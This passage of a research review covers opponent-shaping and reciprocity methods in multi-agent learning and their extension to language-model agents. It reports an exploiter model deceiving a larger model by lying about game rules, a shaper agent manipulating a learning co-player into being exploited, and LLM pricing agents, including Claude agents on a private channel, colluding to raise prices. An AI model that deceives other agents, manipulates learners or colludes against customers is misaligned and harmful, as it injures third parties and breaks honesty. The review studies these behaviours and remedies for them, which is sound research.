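| Method | Most demanding co-player | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA | Agents with fixed policies | Lost 0.05 points per step to a constant defector |
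| Advantage Alignment | Agents with fixed policies, including greedy harvesters | Held up with β = 1, exploited with β = 2 |
| Reciprocators | M-FOS, with training in advance | Scored −1.06 in the IPD to M-FOS's −0.98 |
| DUOS | New exploiters trained against the finished rule | An exploiter in the IPD earned 0.08 more per round than tit-for-tat |

The evidence for reliable reciprocity is weakest for LOQA and Advantage Alignment, because they were tested against fixed co-players, which don't search for the occasional defection that revealed POLA's weakness. Both methods could have the same weakness.

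The Reciprocators' result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the version of M-FOS in Zhou and colleagues' experiments failed to exploit LOLA as well (each scored −1.02). The stronger version, trained with a genetic algorithm, did exploit LOLA, but Zhou and colleagues don't report testing Reciprocators against it.

The DUOS paper reports attempts to reproduce the earlier methods' results before its tournament. Reciprocators shaped naive learners in the IPD in all eight runs with their released code, but in none of eight with their published formula. LOQA learned its published IPD policy in one of three runs with its published settings and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. Because of these results, the tournament excluded both LOQA and Advantage Alignment.

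The failures of Advantage Alignment may come from a mismatch in the setup. No code for its IPD experiment was public and the paper doesn't give the payoffs, so the researchers had to rebuild the method and guess the payoffs. LOQA's failures are harder to attribute to the setup, although six runs is a small sample and the researchers did not repeat its Coin Game experiments.

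## Do the results carry over to language model agents?

Large language models differ from most of the small networks in these experiments in two ways. They have already learned from huge amounts of human writing, and many therefore cooperate before anyone trains them on a game. They can also change their behaviour during a conversation without weight updates, much as the agents of Weis and colleagues adapted within a single game.

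LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, and a language model has billions of them. Researchers have therefore turned to Advantage Alignment and to methods like M-FOS, which need no second derivatives.

### Do language models already reciprocate?

Some of the results do carry over. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including several ten-round versions of the IPD. The first two columns of figures below pool all the games about cooperation.

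| Model | Cooperates after the co-player cooperates | Cooperates after the co-player defects | Cooperates in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to tit-for-tat. In a standard version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If Claude played by the averages in the table, a co-player would get 2.78 points per round by always cooperating, 2.42 by alternating and 1.18 by always defecting. A co-player can still gain by defecting in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro does, because Claude has no later round in which to retaliate.

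Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as holding grudges, because they almost never cooperate right after a co-player defects. Strict tit-for-tat never cooperates then either, so these figures can't show whether Gemini would forgive a co-player that went back to cooperating. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after a co-player cooperated (14%) than after it defected (22%).

These habits change from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. The overall rates also depend on the co-players. The most capable models played only against fixed programs, while the smaller ones also played each other.

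A high rate of cooperation isn't evidence that a language model is reciprocating. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games with a fixed partner and games in which partners keep changing. People cooperated in 56% of decisions with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones, which makes sense because a partner they won't meet again can't repay them. Most of the models barely changed their behavior. Qwen cooperated in every round of both kinds of game, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.

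Language models respond to how a particular co-player behaves. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) matched them with scripted players for 20 rounds. One script followed an extortion strategy and the other a generous one that always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o all cooperated more with the generous player, although their weights never changed. They partly refused to give in to the extortioner, as people often do, whereas a naive learner would give in. They also cooperated more when told beforehand that the co-player was cooperative. In a second experiment with newer models that reason before answering, some kept cooperating in the last round and others consistently defected.

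### What ordinary training does to them

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tests whether language models still cooperate after reinforcement learning. It trains Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion weights on three games of ten rounds each. Each model plays against itself, and each player is trained on its own reward.

The first game was the IPD. The researchers called the moves A and B and left out the game's name, since the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently, and both can see all the values.

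The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Honest players who give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each. If both demand everything, each gets five coins and they average 27.5 points. But within a single round, a player always does better by demanding everything.

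Ordinary training led to greedy play in every game and every model family. In the IPD, the models began with some cooperation and lost it. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then demanded all the coins. So their cooperative habits gave them a better start than random weights would have, but didn't keep them from learning to defect, as naive learners tend to.

### Training them with Advantage Alignment

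The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, which needs an estimate of each player's advantage in every round. The usual method, training a second network to predict returns, has worked poorly with language models.

They replaced that network with a comparison among several games that start from the same random seed, so the players get the same hands in each game. The advantage in round t of one game is the player's return from that round onward minus the average return from the same round onward in the other games of the group. The researchers call this a group-relative baseline. Since luck is the same throughout the group, the remaining differences in return come from what the players did. Half the time, the researchers also matched the agent with an earlier version of itself so that it wouldn't adapt only to its own latest habits.

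In the table below, the "greedy" agent in Split No-Comm always demands everything, and the one in Trust-and-Split comes from ordinary training. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split were trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
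| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |

The trained agents lost little to greedy players and did much better with each other. They also took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators, much as LOLA does when a co-player doesn't retaliate. In the IPD, they earned 2.96 of a possible 3 per round with each other and stopped cooperating after a defection.

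In each of the harder games, the averages include two training runs out of eight that ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum. The method also didn't transfer easily to another model, Olmo 3 7B. All three runs broke down and produced malformed text, though the researchers had reused Qwen's settings unchanged.

Every part of the method mattered in at least one game. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run. Removing the earlier versions of the agent lowered the score in Split No-Comm to 82.7, and removing the group-relative baseline lowered the score in Trust-and-Split to 27.0. Simply telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the IPD but not in the other two games.

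### Can a new learner exploit them?

Unlike the original Advantage Alignment experiments, this study included a co-player that searches for weaknesses. The researchers froze their trained agents and trained a new Qwen model to earn as much as it could against them in Trust-and-Split, and the new model learned to cooperate.

The same test went differently with two models that had no such training: GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights OpenAI has published, and GPT-5 nano, a small closed model. The new learner came to exploit both, partly by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would insist that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and spent its reasoning on arithmetic.

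Both victims used low reasoning effort, and the test with GPT-5 nano was a single run, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models. The exploiter had also trained against each victim specifically. Still, a model with 7 billion weights learned to deceive one with 120 billion. That makes the failure to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents more impressive, but the search for exploits used ordinary reinforcement learning, and a more thorough search might find a weakness it missed.

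### Shaping a language model while it learns

The agents in that test had stopped learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers the case in which the victim keeps updating its weights. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts the idea behind M-FOS to language models. Both agents are copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and answer with a single word-piece such as "C" or "D". One round of training for the shaper goes like this:

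1. The shaper and a naive learner play five games of 20 rounds.
2. After each game, the naive learner updates its weights to increase its own return.
3. The shaper's weights stay fixed throughout the five games. Its prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of how often each of the four outcomes has occurred since the first game, which lets it notice changes in the learner.
4. After the fifth game, the shaper updates its weights to increase its total return over all five.

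In the IPD, mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection paid 1, and a lone defector got 4 while the cooperator got 0. Two naive learners each ended with a payoff of 1. The shaper ended with 3.96 and its co-player with 0.10, so the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and its co-player in almost all of them.

Both agents started out fairly cooperative, but the shaper came to exploit its co-player. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The shaper earned more than 3.67, the most a fixed extortioner could earn in this game against a co-player that always finds its best reply.

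The co-player could have guaranteed itself a payoff of at least 1 by always defecting. One likely reason it didn't learn this is that by the last phase it hardly ever defected, and a policy gradient can't reinforce a move the agent doesn't try. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they ruled out the shaper's extra information as the cause, since an ordinary learner with a running count for the current game still ended in mutual defection. Shapers also succeeded against learners that started out cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

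Shaping raised the joint payoff in two other games. In Stag Hunt, players who hunt stag together get 4 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Nine in ten naive pairs settled on hunting hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper had no reason to exploit the other player, because the same outcome gives both players their highest payoff.

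The other game was an IPD in which the researchers doubled the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation to 6. The shaper then led its co-player to cooperate, and the co-player earned 2.86 instead of 1. This shows that a shaper can teach cooperation to a selfish learner, but the shaper no longer faced a dilemma, and with the ordinary payoffs it exploited its co-player. The experiments paired shapers only with naive learners, so they don't test whether two language model shapers would learn to cooperate, as two M-FOS agents do.

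### A larger test with climate investment

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* also tests Advantage Alignment in a larger economic setting, though with small networks instead of language models. It uses InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought destroy capital, and they become more frequent unless companies spend enough.

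With its original settings, the simulation wasn't much of a dilemma. Even investors that cared almost entirely about companies' environmental scores made little difference to the outcome. The researchers proved for a simplified version that whether companies face a dilemma depends on how much each dollar of spending reduces the risk. If it does too little, nobody should spend, and if it does enough, even a selfish company gains by spending. The dilemma arises in between, where spending helps the companies as a group but not the one that pays. The researchers multiplied the effect of spending by 70 to make the full simulation a dilemma.

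Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than ordinary PPO agents and distributed capital more evenly among companies. PPO agents that maximised the sum of everyone's rewards did well only in markets with no more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment's results held with as many as ten agents.

It is less clear that the agents overcame a dilemma. Selfish agents in a dilemma should spend too little on the common good, but the PPO agents spent more than the Advantage Alignment agents and ended with about the same climate risk. The Advantage Alignment agents seem to have gained by spending at the right moments and sharing the cost.

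The researchers also found that Advantage Alignment has a temporary bias towards cooperation. Early in training, agents improve faster than their estimates of future returns can adjust, so their results keep exceeding those estimates. The method then favours whatever helps the other agents, much as training on summed rewards would. The bias fades once the estimates catch up, but by then it may have steered the agents away from defection. The group-relative baseline in the language model study should avoid this bias, because it compares games that the same agents play at the same stage of training.

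The climate experiments are better evidence that the method can handle a complicated economy than that its agents reciprocate, because no experiment included a company that refused to pay its share.

### When reciprocity harms other people

In all these games, the researchers count cooperation as a success because it raises the players' returns, but it may harm people outside the game. Suppose two shops each choose between a high and a low price. Each earns more by undercutting the other, but both earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. A shop that charges the high price only as long as its rival does meets Zhao and colleagues' definition of reciprocity-based cooperation, though its customers would call this collusion.

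Language models can reach such prices without instructions to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. They told patient agents to maximise long-term profit and impatient agents to maximise short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
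| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The pattern fits reciprocity, which needs patient sellers that can see their rival's past prices and so can punish a price cut. But we can't tell from high prices, or from high self-play scores, how an agent would respond to a defection. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't identify the mechanism.

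Differences between the agents' learning methods also kept prices down. Agents with different methods failed to cooperate in the DUOS tournament, which was a weakness there, but in a market this failure protects customers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar experiments with three to eight Claude agents. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. The agreements are clear collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price in a competitive market, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were. Claude agents were less successful in an IPD with communication, where they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

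All this evidence comes from simulations. Companies have begun to let language models set prices, but Keppo and colleagues note that this is too recent to have produced much public data.

A warning in the prompt may not be enough to prevent collusion. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies with DeepSeek-V3.1. The warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor lowered them further.
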